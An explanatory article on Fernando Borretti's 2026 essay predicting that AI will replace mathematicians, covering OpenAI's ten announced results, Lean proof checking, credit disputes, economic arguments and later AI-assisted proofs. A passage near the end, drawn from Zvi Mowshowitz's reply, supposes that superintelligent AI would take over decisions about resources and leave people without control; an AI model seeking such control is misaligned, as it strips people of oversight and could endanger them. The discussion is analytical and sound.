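# "Mathematics Without Mathematicians": Fernando Borretti's essay on AI replacing mathematicians, and the evidence for and against it

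## The essay and the OpenAI announcement it answered

*Mathematics Without Mathematicians* (2026) is a short essay by the programmer Fernando Borretti, who argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will leave human mathematicians with no necessary role. Borretti published it on his website on 2 August 2026. The day before, OpenAI had announced ten new results on long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all produced by a model it had not yet released. Borretti considers seven versions of the common expectation that mathematicians will keep some part of the job, such as choosing the problems or explaining the answers, and predicts that each will prove wrong.

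Borretti writes about mathematics as an outsider. He is a programmer for hire who works on compilers (programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run), databases and technical writing. He also designed the programming language Austral, the subject of LambdaClass' *Interview with Fernando Borretti about Austral*. He says that the result on error-correcting codes is the only one of the ten in an area he knows well enough to see that it matters. For the other nine, he takes the word of mathematicians he trusts.

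*Mathematics Without Mathematicians* is 1,064 words long and is mostly a list of expectations in quotation marks, each followed by a reply. Borretti calls the expectations "copes", slang for comforting stories people tell themselves to avoid facing something painful. His replies are blunt, and some are two sentences long, but he says he wants to help readers "metabolize the implications of this technology". He ends by insisting that nothing people do is inevitable. He also says most of the argument would still hold if botany replaced mathematics.

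In a closing note, Borretti says he phrased everything as certain "for simplicity". His forecast depends on AI continuing to improve as it has for about six years. It also depends on AI reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and then superintelligence, which Borretti (2026) defined in a November newsletter as AI much better than the top humans at almost all cognitive tasks.

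### What OpenAI announced

A proof is a chain of reasoning in which every step follows logically from agreed starting points or earlier theorems. A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed as probably true but nobody has yet proved or refuted. Open problems include conjectures as well as questions to which nobody has a confident answer, such as how large some quantity can get. Progress on that kind of question often means proving a bound, a value that the quantity cannot exceed or cannot fall below.

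OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, of 1 August 2026, lists these results:

1. Sphere packing: new upper bounds on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions, down to a value that specialists know as the Cohn–Elkies threshold.
2. Codes: exponentially better upper bounds on the size of binary codes, and similar bounds for spherical codes, which are sets of well-separated points on a high-dimensional sphere.
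3. Non-sofic groups: a construction of a group (a collection of operations that combine the way the symmetries of an object do) that finite groups of permutations cannot approximate.
4. Connes's rigidity conjecture: a disproof of the idea that a certain kind of infinite-dimensional algebra always determines the group behind it.
5. Arithmetic circuits: new lower bounds on the number of additions and multiplications it takes to compute the permanent, a close relative of the determinant of a matrix.
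6. Quantum parallel repetition: a proof that when two players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game they cannot always win, their chance of winning every copy shrinks exponentially.
7. Closest vector problem: a proof that finding the point of a regular grid nearest to a given target is hard even approximately, a question that bears on cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers.
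8. Ehrhart's volume conjecture: the largest possible volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it.
9. Multicolour Ramsey numbers: join every pair of points in a set with a line in one of *k* colours, and once the set is large enough a one-coloured triangle must appear. The size at which this happens grows faster than exponentially in *k*.
10. Extremal graph theory: results on two conjectures about how many links a network can have while avoiding given patterns.

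The last two items settle three problems from the long list left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The third item drew the most press attention. The mathematician Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea of soficity in 1999, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, nobody had shown in the 27 years since whether a non-sofic group exists.

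The model was an internal version of Astra, which OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. OpenAI estimated that the tokens used to solve all ten problems would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of Sol, an earlier model, or about $200 a problem. The software developer Simon Willison misread the figure as $2,000 per problem in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026), written on the day of the announcement. Either way, the sum is tiny next to a mathematician's salary, though it leaves out the cost of building Astra and of any failed attempts.

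OpenAI's staff then worked with the same model to turn the arguments into 249 pages of manuscripts. The model next rewrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI also released the model's account of how it found each argument. Willison thought this was a decent level of openness but wanted to see the prompts, and noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs and credited the mathematical arguments to the system. It ended the announcement by saying it hoped mathematicians would "place them in context" and develop the ideas through new research. Borretti, writing the next day, expected this to be one of the jobs mathematicians would lose.

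### The result on codes

A binary code is a set of equal-length strings of 0s and 1s, called codewords. A sender transmits only codewords, so a receiver who gets any other string knows noise has damaged the message. The code's minimum distance is the smallest number of positions in which two different codewords differ.

The standard small example is a code that the American mathematician Richard Hamming devised around 1950. It adds three check bits to every four message bits. The first check bit is chosen so that it and message bits 1, 2 and 4 contain an even number of 1s. The second does the same with bits 1, 3 and 4, and the third with bits 2, 3 and 4. The four message bits can be chosen freely, so there are 2⁴ = 16 codewords, each 7 bits long. The message 0000 becomes 0000000 and the message 1000 becomes 1000110. These codewords differ in three places, and every other pair differs in at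 least three. This minimum distance of 3 lets the receiver correct a single flipped bit, because the damaged string differs from the true codeword in one place and from every other codeword in at least two.

No code of the same length and distance can have more than 16 codewords. There are 2⁷ = 128 strings of length 7. Each codeword forms a group of eight with the seven strings that differ from it in exactly one place. Two groups cannot share a string, because their codewords would then differ in at most two places, which the code's distance rules out. So the number of codewords times 8 is at most 128, and 128 / 8 = 16. This is called an upper bound on code size. At length 7 an actual code reaches the bound, so the maximum is exactly 16.

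For long codes, the lower and upper bounds on the number of codewords are far apart. Let *n* be the length and δ the minimum distance divided by *n*. For δ = 0.3, an argument from the 1950s by Edgar Gilbert and Rom Varshamov guarantees that codes with about 2^(0.119*n*) codewords exist. The upper bound had stood since 1977, when Robert McEliece, Eugene Rodemich, Howard Rumsey and Lloyd Welch derived it by linear programming. For δ in this range, it is roughly 2 to the power *n* · H(½ − √(δ(1 − δ))), where H(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*). With δ = 0.3, that comes to about 2^(0.25*n*).

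"Exponentially improved" means that the exponent is lower. Suppose, for illustration, that a new proof lowered it from 0.25 to 0.24. The ceiling would fall by a factor of 2¹⁰, about a thousand, at length 1,000, and by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits, at length 10,000. A proof that only halved the ceiling at every length would leave the exponent unchanged. Astra's proof lowers the exponent at any prescribed minimum distance.

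The result lowers the upper bound on the size of the best long codes, but their exact size remains unknown. Borretti writes in his first line that OpenAI announced "the solution to ten open problems", which is too strong for the single result he could judge.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians accept a proof on paper once experts have read it and found no gaps, which can take months. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it. In Lean, a mathematical statement works like a specification, and a proof is code that has to meet it. Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts each step of the code only if the rules of logic allow it.

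To formalise the ceiling of 16, someone would first define strings, distance and codes, then state that any code of length 7 and minimum distance at least 3 has at most 16 members. They would then have to spell out every step of the proof, including why two groups of eight cannot overlap, which a human reader accepts at a glance. Much of the groundwork for such proofs is already in mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean on which new proofs build. *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied* quotes Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project at Imperial College London, which teaches undergraduates to use Lean, as saying that mathematicians "cannot get anywhere without also using mathlib". Borretti calls the library the "cathedral of algebra".

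In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing step, and Lean flags any proof that contains it as incomplete. Quartz (2026) reported that the files for the ten results contain no "sorry". Anyone with a copy of Lean can therefore confirm the proofs without trusting OpenAI or its model. A person still has to check that each formal statement matches the headline claim in English, because Lean's kernel only confirms that the code proves the formal statement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) raised this point in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026), and added that so far things looked good.

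### The first wording and the second

Lean also doesn't check where an idea came from, and this caused trouble for OpenAI. The first version of its announcement said that all ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Within days, mathematicians had found recent human work in two of the most admired proofs, as Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported. The sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016, but the manuscript presented it as new. Miller called this research misconduct. The key step for the non-sofic group combines ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, described the result as "creative and at the same time elementary". The proof about quantum games also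 starts from a 2016 theorem, by the computer scientist Henry Yuen.

Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best in the paper to credit earlier ideas, and blamed the company's publicity for the overstatement. OpenAI promised small updates to the paper and changed the announcement to say that each result resolved, or made substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) repeated this softer claim when Astra came out in September.

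The revision drops the claim that people had made no progress and the implication that all ten problems are finished, which suits the codes result much better. The theorems still stand. The episode is a modest problem for Borretti's argument, which depends on AI doing better research than people. A machine that assembles published ideas into a proof nobody else had found has done that, at least on this problem. But some of those ideas came from human work no more than ten years old, and the ten results cannot show how such a system would do once people stopped supplying new ones.

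### The problems Astra failed on, and the ones another model solved

Ten successes mean little without the number of attempts, and OpenAI has given no count. Noam Brown, a researcher there, did say that the company had tried other major problems without success, in remarks that Mowshowitz collected. None of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that carried a million dollars each, had yielded. Brown added that OpenAI had spent little on each problem and could push much further. (That November a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis.)

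Levent Alpöge ran a rough control experiment with Claude Fable, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic that he had earlier used to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. He gave Fable the same ten problems with a generic prompt, no internet access and no human help. After 24 hours it had solved five, numbers 4 to 8 in the list above. Fable and OpenAI's model found essentially the same argument only for Ehrhart's conjecture, so it is hard to attribute the other four solutions to leaks. Other users got both Fable and Sol to prove in an ordinary chat window that non-sofic groups exist.

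The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, took Alpöge's result as proof that OpenAI had oversold Astra. Mowshowitz concluded instead that older models had been capable of such proofs for some time, but nobody had asked them for any. Alpöge had a large advantage, however, because he knew which ten problems to try. His rerun is good evidence that Fable can prove hard theorems, but almost no evidence about whether a model could have picked those ten out of the thousands available. OpenAI's staff had picked them, partly by trial and error.

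### Why mathematics came early

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The method works best in verifiable domains, where a computer can do the scoring, because the model can then practise on an enormous scale without people marking its work. Formal proof is close to ideal because the proof checker Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Coding is also verifiable, since a program can be run against tests.

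The ten problems fell well within this area. Mowshowitz observes that they were precisely stated and that their solutions were easy to verify. Often the answer was a concrete new object, there was plenty of related theory to use, and few people had been working on the problems.

Borretti acknowledges this difficulty in his closing note. He says that probably the best argument against AI progress is that reinforcement learning may generalise poorly, so that gains in formal mathematics and coding will not carry over to work that relies on intuition. "Maybe true", he concedes, but he points to the billions of dollars and thousands of very smart people devoted to solving the problem. Those resources are a reason to expect a lot of effort, but not necessarily success. Most of his predictions depend on that success, because they concern things Lean cannot check, such as whether a problem is worth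 posing or an explanation is good.

### How Borretti came to this view

Borretti would probably have written a different essay a year or two earlier. In *The Education of a Doomer* (2026), a post of 8 September, he describes going from general excitement about AI to extreme concern. He used to reason that automation had removed nearly all the jobs of 1790 and left people richer, so there would be demand for some kind of work from him. He also expected then that alignment, getting AI systems to act on human values and intentions, would be a normal engineering problem, and assumed that people would want to stay in control.

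He gives a different reason for abandoning each belief. He says reinforcement learning made models more capable but also harder to understand and more prone to serious misbehaviour. People began letting AI write for them and treating ChatGPT as an oracle, and he concluded that they would hand over control without much of a struggle. His own trade changed within about a year, and he found that discussion of it had become shallower. He presents all this as an accumulation of small observations, and none of it is systematic evidence.

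Borretti first applied the economic belief to politics. In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, the post immediately before the mathematics essay, he argues that ordinary people have a say in how their country is run because they can stop working. He says a group has power if it can coordinate and has either weapons or work that others depend on. Once AI drives the trucks and runs the factories, he argues, a strike threatens nobody. He allows that people might move up to new kinds of work, as they have for two hundred years, but replies that a strike of podcasters or personal chefs would not worry a government.

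The mathematics essay withdraws that allowance. Choosing problems for an AI and teaching what it finds are the "one level up" jobs that people hope to move to, and *The Education of a Doomer* summarizes the essay as claiming that AI can do those jobs too. But the earlier post also lists ways its forecast could turn out wrong, in order of likelihood. The second is "enduring complementarity", in which AI remains great at some things and poor at others and people keep the more abstract work, which would leave mathematicians with something to do.

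## The essay's argument, objection by objection

The first item on Borretti's list is "moving the goalposts", which he dismisses in one line as obvious and not worth addressing. The phrase describes people who declare, each time a computer passes a test, that the test never measured anything important. But people sometimes have good reason to revise a test. When Mowshowitz discussed whether Astra counted as AGI, he saw both goalpost-moving and honest correction of earlier ideas about what intelligence is.

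The seven objections below give reasons to think that people will keep a role in mathematics. In answer to the objections about direction, teaching and selection, Borretti predicts that AI will do the work better than people. He answers the other four by appealing, in turn, to the length of a human life, competition between firms, the usefulness of mathematics and people's need for an audience.

### Direction, teaching and selection

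The direction objection is that people will choose the problems and research areas that AI works on. Borretti replies that AI will surpass people in intuition and "taste", meaning the ability to tell which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. He predicts that at some point a person who steers the AI will get worse results than one who says "here's a proof checker, have fun" and pays for the tokens.

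This is a stronger claim than saying AI will have better judgement on average. Suppose an AI picks 100 problems, of which 60 would turn out fruitful. A person replaces 20 of the picks, and 8 of the replacements turn out fruitful. If the discarded picks were typical, 12 of them would have been fruitful, so the total falls from 60 to 56. But a person who knew where the AI tends to go wrong might discard 20 picks of which only 6 would have been fruitful, and then the total rises to 62. The person's success rate is 40% in both cases, compared with the AI's 60%. For steering to be useless, people must also lose the ability to spot the AI's weak areas, or the AI must stop having any.

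Borretti gives no evidence for this in the essay. He offered a reason of sorts in a 20 August newsletter post, *Our Servants Will Do That For Us*, where he argues that drudgery and meaningful work are "in the same complexity class", so a technology that automates one will automate the other. Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by the time or memory needed to solve them. Borretti uses the term loosely, since nobody has measured how hard it is to choose a good conjecture. Whether models that learn from checkable proofs also pick up this kind of judgement is an empirical question.

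Directing mathematics involves choice as well as prediction. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, a guest post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, urges mathematicians to ask what they want to happen to their field instead of what will happen to it. Aaronson introduces the idea as a last stronghold, in which people impose their will about which mathematics is interesting. Better judgement can't settle that choice, just as a waiter may know which dish the kitchen makes best but knows less than the diner about what the diner wants to eat. Even the person in Borretti's example has decided to spend money on mathematics instead of something else. That leaves a role for a patron, who need not be a mathematician.

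The teaching objection is that people will explain and teach what AI finds. Borretti answers that AI will teach better, and that there will be no human audience for writing that explains frontier mathematics. The second answer assumes that people will have given up trying to follow the frontier, which he argues for only later. He also says little in either answer about the teaching that earns many university mathematicians their salaries, which is in calculus and other centuries-old subjects. Those courses have an audience, so Borretti would have to rely on AI being the better teacher and on students not minding the change.

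Borretti calls the selection objection "a nice cope". In this objection, AIs are explorers who send back Lean proofs, while people discuss the results, decide which ones matter and work them into mathlib. Borretti replies that AIs will build the library on their own and design it better than people would. Which design is better depends on who uses the library. Someone who adds a theorem has to choose how general to make it and how to connect it to what is already there. If the users are AIs, an AI can try several designs and keep the one that makes later proofs easiest, so his prediction looks reasonable. If people are supposed to learn from the library, an AI can still do most of the writing, but it needs human readers to test whether the design works.

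### Study and understanding

One objection is that people will become students of the mathematics AI finds. Borretti thinks this will work only for a time. He expects AIs to eventually go so deep into the "deductive closure of mathlib" (everything that follows logically from what the library contains) that nobody could get from elementary mathematics to the frontier in one lifetime, even with a narrow focus.

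His answer compares *D*, the years of study it takes to reach the frontier of one narrow speciality, with *L*, the years a person has for it. Nobody can study the frontier once *D* is larger than *L*. If *D* is 10 today, *L* is 50, and AI adds two years to *D* every year, then *D* reaches 50 after 20 years. The financier Alexander Gerko, whose prediction Mowshowitz reports, expects much faster progress, with fifty years of mathematics done in two.

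But *D* falls when somebody finds a shorter route to the frontier. Calculus was at the edge of knowledge in the seventeenth century, and teenagers now learn the basics in a year. Borretti predicts that AI will teach better than people do, which should shorten the route too. If better teaching halved the time needed for every topic, *D* in the example would take 45 years to reach 50. This would only delay the crossover, unless teaching kept improving as fast as the frontier moved. Even after the crossover, people could still study AI mathematics from behind, though they couldn't catch up.

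The mathematician Elliot Glazer doubts that the frontier will become unreachable in this way. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, he calls it naive to extrapolate to mathematics from chess, where computers have found forced wins that take more than 500 moves and seem to have no simpler explanation. He expects powerful mathematical ideas to break down into pieces small enough for people to understand. Both his view and Borretti's are guesses about what undiscovered mathematics is like.

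The understanding objection is that people must understand AI's results before anyone can use them. Borretti's answer to whether we will understand them is "We won't!" He thinks the audience for AI mathematics will be other AIs, some using it for science and others turning that science into engineering. Firms that employ people to understand the results will, he argues, lose to firms that don't. He expects a "demon-haunted world" full of marvellous devices that work on principles nobody understands.

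A firm that pays people to understand its mathematics also accepts a delay, and it loses to its rivals only if it gets too little in return. The maker of a phone battery might get very little. The maker of an aircraft might catch an expensive mistake, or might need an explanation to satisfy a regulator. If the regulator required an explanation from every manufacturer, the firm would not be at a disadvantage, because no rival could save money by leaving it out. Borretti doesn't consider such rules in his answer. His answer also leaves out pure mathematics that no firm uses, for which he needs a different argument.

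### Chess and private practice

The objection Borretti finds most interesting is that people still play chess, even though computers have long been superhuman at it. He answers that chess is self-contained, whereas mathematics helps people understand things like the orbits of the planets and how a drug binds to a protein. He links to an article on what the physicist Eugene Wigner called the "unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics" in the natural sciences. There is also little demand for games between two superhuman computers, so they don't outcompete human players, but a superhuman mathematician would be worth a lot of money.

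This explains why someone would build and pay for such a machine, but not why everyone else would stop doing mathematics. Cars are useful and faster than any runner. They ended most jobs carrying messages on foot, but people still run. If mathematics goes the same way, people will lose the work they were paid to do because it was useful, but may keep doing the rest.

The private practice objection is that people will go on doing mathematics for its own sake. Borretti replies that mathematics has a social context, and that very few people can keep up any activity for long on intrinsic motivation alone. People want to be useful, and they care about status. His evidence is what happened to him and his colleagues in programming, although he says he still writes code for pleasure.

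Borretti made the case at more length in October in *No Man Is an Island* (2026). He argues that intellectual work needs two things nobody can supply alone, a shared body of work to build on and motivation. Love of the subject comes and goes like other emotions, and the wish to contribute to a common project and be esteemed for it keeps people working when that love fades. A published paper gives others material to build on, and their citations give its author a reason to write another. Once AI makes both contributions redundant, the exchange stops. Borretti expects some individual students and practitioners to remain but "no living community of mathematicians", which is a much weaker claim than mathematics without any mathematicians.

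An exchange like this can also sustain itself. Suppose there are 100 mathematicians, each of whom carries on only if at least 40 others do. While all 100 are active, nobody has a reason to leave. If something drives 70 away, the remaining 30 are too few to carry on, so they leave as well. For Borretti to be right, AI has to shrink the community below the size it needs to sustain itself, and he doesn't estimate what that size is. He also treats being useful to the world and having the respect of one's peers as inseparable, but chess players still compete for their peers' respect even though their play is of little use to the world.

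Borretti has met people who would welcome the collapse because it would drive out those chasing citations and leave only those who love the subject. He thinks this view of human beings is unrealistic. A less drastic possibility is to change what earns esteem. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want mathematicians to move away from an "ownership culture" that rewards whoever publishes a result first. They propose that departments give more weight to talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring when hiring. A mathematician could then gain a reputation for understanding a theorem that an AI had proved. Universities would have to coordinate this change in hiring, but the proposal shows that the motive Borretti expects to disappear depends partly on rules that mathematicians set themselves.

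### The reasoning the answers share

Much of the essay follows one pattern, which can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI does a certain role in mathematics better and more cheaply than people.
2. If so, rivals will outcompete anyone who keeps people in that role.
3. Anyone who loses to rivals in this way either replaces the people or goes out of business.
4. So people leave the role.

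The argument is valid as long as everyone who keeps people in the role is exposed to the competition. In his answers on direction, teaching and selection, Borretti asserts the first premise and mostly leaves the second to the reader. He states the second outright when he discusses understanding, and in his answer on chess he explains why there would be competition in mathematics at all. In his answers on study and private practice, people leave because they can't keep up or lose heart, without any rival having to beat them.

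The first premise alone doesn't imply that mathematicians will be replaced. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, assumes that AI will soon be superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics, but argues that human understanding can deepen even as the production of interesting mathematics depends on it less. A political scientist commenting on Mowshowitz's post argued that nearly everyone already works knowing that someone else is better, and that millions of people play basketball without being Michael Jordan. The comparison is flawed because a company can run as many copies of an AI as it has computers for. Jordan couldn't play in every game, and the best human mathematician has a limited number of hours, which leaves work for others.

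Borretti's step from "better" to "outcompeted" also depends on buyers not caring whether a person took part. Buyers of steel generally care about quality and price. People who buy concert tickets usually want to see someone play, even though a recording may have fewer wrong notes. Mathematics has both kinds of buyer. An engineering firm that needs an equation solved wants the solution. A student who pays for a seminar may want time with someone who has struggled with the same problem, and a university may want people who understand the subject, regardless of who proves the theorems.

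The third premise fits universities badly. Unlike a firm, which closes if it loses its customers, a mathematics department is funded by tuition, taxes and gifts, so it can keep doing something inefficient for decades if its funders approve. Governments fund orchestras on that basis, but they also cut orchestras' budgets. This kind of funding gives mathematicians some protection from the market but makes them dependent on whoever sets the budget.

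### What comparative advantage can and can't do

Economists typically use comparative advantage to explain why a worker who is worse than others at everything can still have work to do. David Ricardo made the argument about countries in 1817. Even if Portugal can make both wine and cloth with less labour than England, both countries gain from trade if each concentrates on the product in which it has a comparative advantage, meaning the one for which it gives up less of the other product than its trading partner would.

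In a hypothetical laboratory with one AI system and one mathematician, the AI can find 100 proofs or write 20 explanations of proofs in a day. The mathematician can find one proof or write two explanations. The laboratory needs ten explanations a day and as many proofs as it can get. Working alone, the AI spends half the day on explanations and finds 50 proofs in the other half. If the mathematician writes two of the explanations, the AI writes the other eight in 40% of its day and finds 60 proofs in the rest.

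So the mathematician, who is ten times slower than the AI at explaining and a hundred times slower at proving, adds ten proofs to the day's total by explaining, but would add only one by looking for proofs directly. In the time each needs for one explanation, the AI could find five proofs and the mathematician only half of one. If the laboratory dismissed its mathematician, it would fall behind a rival that kept one, which is the opposite of what Borretti's second premise implies.

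The gain depends on the AI's time being scarce, which weakens the reply. Suppose the laboratory can rent a second AI for $1,000 a day. That AI would write the mathematician's two explanations in a tenth of a day, so the laboratory will pay at most $100 for them. If the rent falls to $50 a day, it will pay at most $5. In general, the mathematician's daily wage can't exceed *r* × *h*/*a*, where *r* is the daily rent of an AI, *h* is the number of explanations the mathematician writes in a day and *a* is the number the AI writes. This ceiling falls as AI gets cheaper (lower *r*) or faster (higher *a*).

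The people in this example keep their comparative advantage throughout, but their wage can still fall below what they need to live on, or below what they could earn doing something else. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some farm work after the tractor arrived, but on most farms that work no longer covered the cost of their feed. OpenAI's estimate of about $200 in tokens per problem gives a rough idea of how low pay could fall in mathematics. A buyer who wanted only one of those ten proofs, and knew that AI could find it, would have no reason to pay a person more than that, even though the proof might take them years.

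The time spent on supervision can cancel the gain. At 20 explanations in a 24-hour day, the AI takes 72 minutes to write one. If it needs longer than that to check and repair the mathematician's version, the laboratory does better without the mathematician, even an unpaid one. Borretti's remark about firms that keep humans in the loop fits this case.

All this concerns work that AI can do in full. Where a human contribution is indispensable, cheaper AI makes it more valuable. If nobody could use a theorem until a person had spent an hour judging it, a large increase in theorems would raise the price of that hour. In *Possible Futures*, published on 12 November, Borretti (2026) describes both outcomes for a world in which AI stops short of superintelligence. Under "Enduring Complementarity", which he had already allowed for, people move up to managing AI and dealing with one another. Workers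 lose some bargaining power, but most of them are fine. Under "Permanent Underclass", AI automates almost all jobs anyway and labour's contribution to output goes to zero, so all income comes from owning capital or from welfare. Comparative advantage can't be used to predict which outcome to expect, because people would have one in both, even though it would pay almost nothing in the second.

### How firmly Borretti assumes progress

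Borretti has returned several times in his newsletter to the assumption that AI will keep improving as it has for about six years, and he is more confident in some parts of that assumption than in others.

In *Taking AI Seriously*, a post of 15 November 2026, Borretti complains about programmers whose advice assumes that AI will stay as it is on the day they write. He compares their successive positions to propaganda from a state that is losing a war, in which the victories take place ever closer to the capital. At first they said that AI could complete a line of code but needed a person who knew the whole project. Later they said that it could write the code but needed a person to review it. Now they say that code was never the hard part and that the real skill is talking to the customer. Borretti adds two positions that he expects next. In the second, a model turns a specification directly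 into low-level machine instructions every morning.

The direction, teaching and selection objections are also retreats from proving theorems. These retreats are a good reason to distrust anyone who says that AI will stop where it is now. They are weaker evidence about where the retreat will end, because people can abandon four positions and still hold the fifth. In another post, *Futurism Is Always Extreme*, Borretti argues that rigorous thinking about the long term can only produce extreme outcomes. His example of a model starts from two premises, that people are currently smarter than computers and that computers are improving faster. If those rates continue for long enough, computers must eventually surpass people. The model assumes that they will continue, which is the main point in dispute.

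Borretti is much more cautious about what superintelligence would achieve. In *ASI as a Black Box*, written the day after *Taking AI Seriously*, he says that very little follows from the definition of superintelligence alone. Human geniuses set a lower bound on what such a system could do, but in most areas no theory sets an upper bound. Scientific discovery, for example, depends on intelligence, existing knowledge and access to observations, and nobody knows how much each one matters. He uses the term "intelligence elasticity of scientific discovery" for how much faster discovery would go with a given increase in intelligence. He doesn't know its value, but he guesses that superintelligence would speed up science.

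This uncertainty matters for the understanding objection, where Borretti imagines AI mathematics feeding into AI science and then into AI engineering. If experiments are the slow part, understanding the mathematics first delays a firm relatively little. Suppose a drug takes five years of trials. Taking a month to make sure people understand the calculations behind it would add less than 2% to the total, and a rival that skipped the month would gain almost nothing. The competitive pressure he describes is strongest where new mathematics can go straight into a product, as it can in software.

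### Mowshowitz's reply

Few people seem to have answered the essay directly. Mowshowitz responded on 3 August, the day after it appeared, in a few paragraphs of his long post on OpenAI's ten results. He agrees with Borretti about every objection except the one about private practice. He writes that AI will have better taste than people and be better at everything else, so people won't remain in "the core math loop".

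Mowshowitz isn't worried that people will stop studying mathematics, provided the world otherwise goes well, because the right kind of person loves it and there will be plenty of time. He thinks a lot of mathematics happens outside any social setting or in settings that can survive, and he compares mathematics competitions to chess. He adds that much mathematical work was famously useless, and recalls the old joke in which a mathematician hears that his work has found an application and replies, "you take that back".

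Neither writer has data on how many mathematicians would continue without an audience. Mowshowitz's claim is easier to defend because it requires only some of them to. Borretti answered the chess objection by saying that mathematics, unlike chess, is useful. Mowshowitz says he agrees, but his own remark about useless mathematics counts against that answer. If a good part of mathematics was never useful, the answer fails for that part.

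He then turns to who would pay for mathematics. In the exchange he reprints, Daniel Litt describes a nightmare in which mathematics departments play AI like a slot machine for theorems and fail to train a new generation, until the subject dies because nobody cares enough to continue. Litt doesn't think this is likely. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich asks why anyone would produce mathematics that people don't value, since someone has to pay the electric bill. Carles Sáez, another participant, concludes that pure mathematics would probably stop. Mowshowitz disagrees with that too. If people still control the resources in a very rich world, he expects them to pay for advanced mathematics because it is cool and sometimes useful.

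His real worry is about that "if", and he takes it from Max von Hippel, who asked Kontorovich why we should assume that a human is paying the electric bill. Mowshowitz expects AI that is superintelligent at mathematics to become superintelligent at everything else soon afterwards, partly because much AI research is also easy to check. A researcher who speeds something up, for example, can measure the improvement. People would then no longer decide where resources go. Litt attributes a future in which nobody digests the proofs to a loss of skill, but Mowshowitz thinks the reason would be that no people were around to read them.

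Borretti's argument needs a buyer with no preference for human involvement, and an AI that controlled the money might well be one. It would have no reason to pay for a seminar or keep a mathematics department open unless its makers had given it one. Whether people would lose control in this way is a much larger question, separate from whether AI can choose good problems, and Borretti's predictions about mathematics don't depend on the answer. Mowshowitz doubts that people would survive for long after losing control. If he is right, the loss of mathematicians' jobs would be a small part of the damage.

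## What AI systems proved after the essay, and what people contributed

Borretti expects AI to eventually do better mathematics if people don't choose its problems. Six results from the four months after his essay show how far mathematics has moved towards that.

People can direct an AI by choosing the question and by steering the work once it starts, either by suggesting a method or by calling off an approach that isn't working. People had posed the questions in all six cases. The steering ranged from a single prompt to a team moving thousands of AI agents between problems.

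| Result | Who chose the problem | Where the main idea came from | Who wrote it up | What a computer checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September: a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time | OpenAI's staff, from the Millennium Prize list | AI agents, after staff passed findings between groups of them | OpenAI's AI system | The whole proof |
| OpenAI, 6 October: solutions or partial results on 372 problems | OpenAI's staff, who tried about 4,000 open problems | The model, mostly from one prompt per problem | The model | About 45% of the papers |
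| OpenAI, 26 October: the quantum theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined in four dimensions | OpenAI, from the Millennium Prize list | AI, building on earlier human work | OpenAI, using AI | The whole proof |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge, 20 November: a smooth flow can reach unlimited speed with no outside force | The two mathematicians | A strategy that specialists expected, which the pair carried out with heavy use of AI | The two mathematicians and AI | The whole proof |
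| Khanna, Putterman and Song, 23 November: a computer can find the cheapest way to connect a network in time proportional to the network's size, without making random choices | Computer scientists, decades earlier | GPT-6.2 Astra | The three authors, who simplified the AI's argument | The authors did the verifying |
| Google DeepMind, December: one case of a 1980s prediction about the statistics of class groups is true | Number theorists, in the 1980s | AI agents, with guidance from Carlo Pagano | Google DeepMind | The main theorems |

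### A fluid with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f and ∇ · u = 0,

where *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, ν is the viscosity, which smooths the motion out, and *f* is any outside force. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the Millennium Prize problems, accepts a proof of any one of four statements as a solution. Statements A and B hold that a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, either in unbounded space or in a space that repeats itself. Statements C and D hold that a flow can break down in those two settings, and they allow a smooth outside force.

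OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually full account of what the staff did. On 1 September they heard a rumour that someone had resolved two Millennium problems, and they started their newest internal model on all the open ones. For the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups of agents were assigned statements A and B, and others C and D. The staff also set some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (ν = 0). Nearly 100 agents answered that question for a flow with no outside force in about 50 hours.

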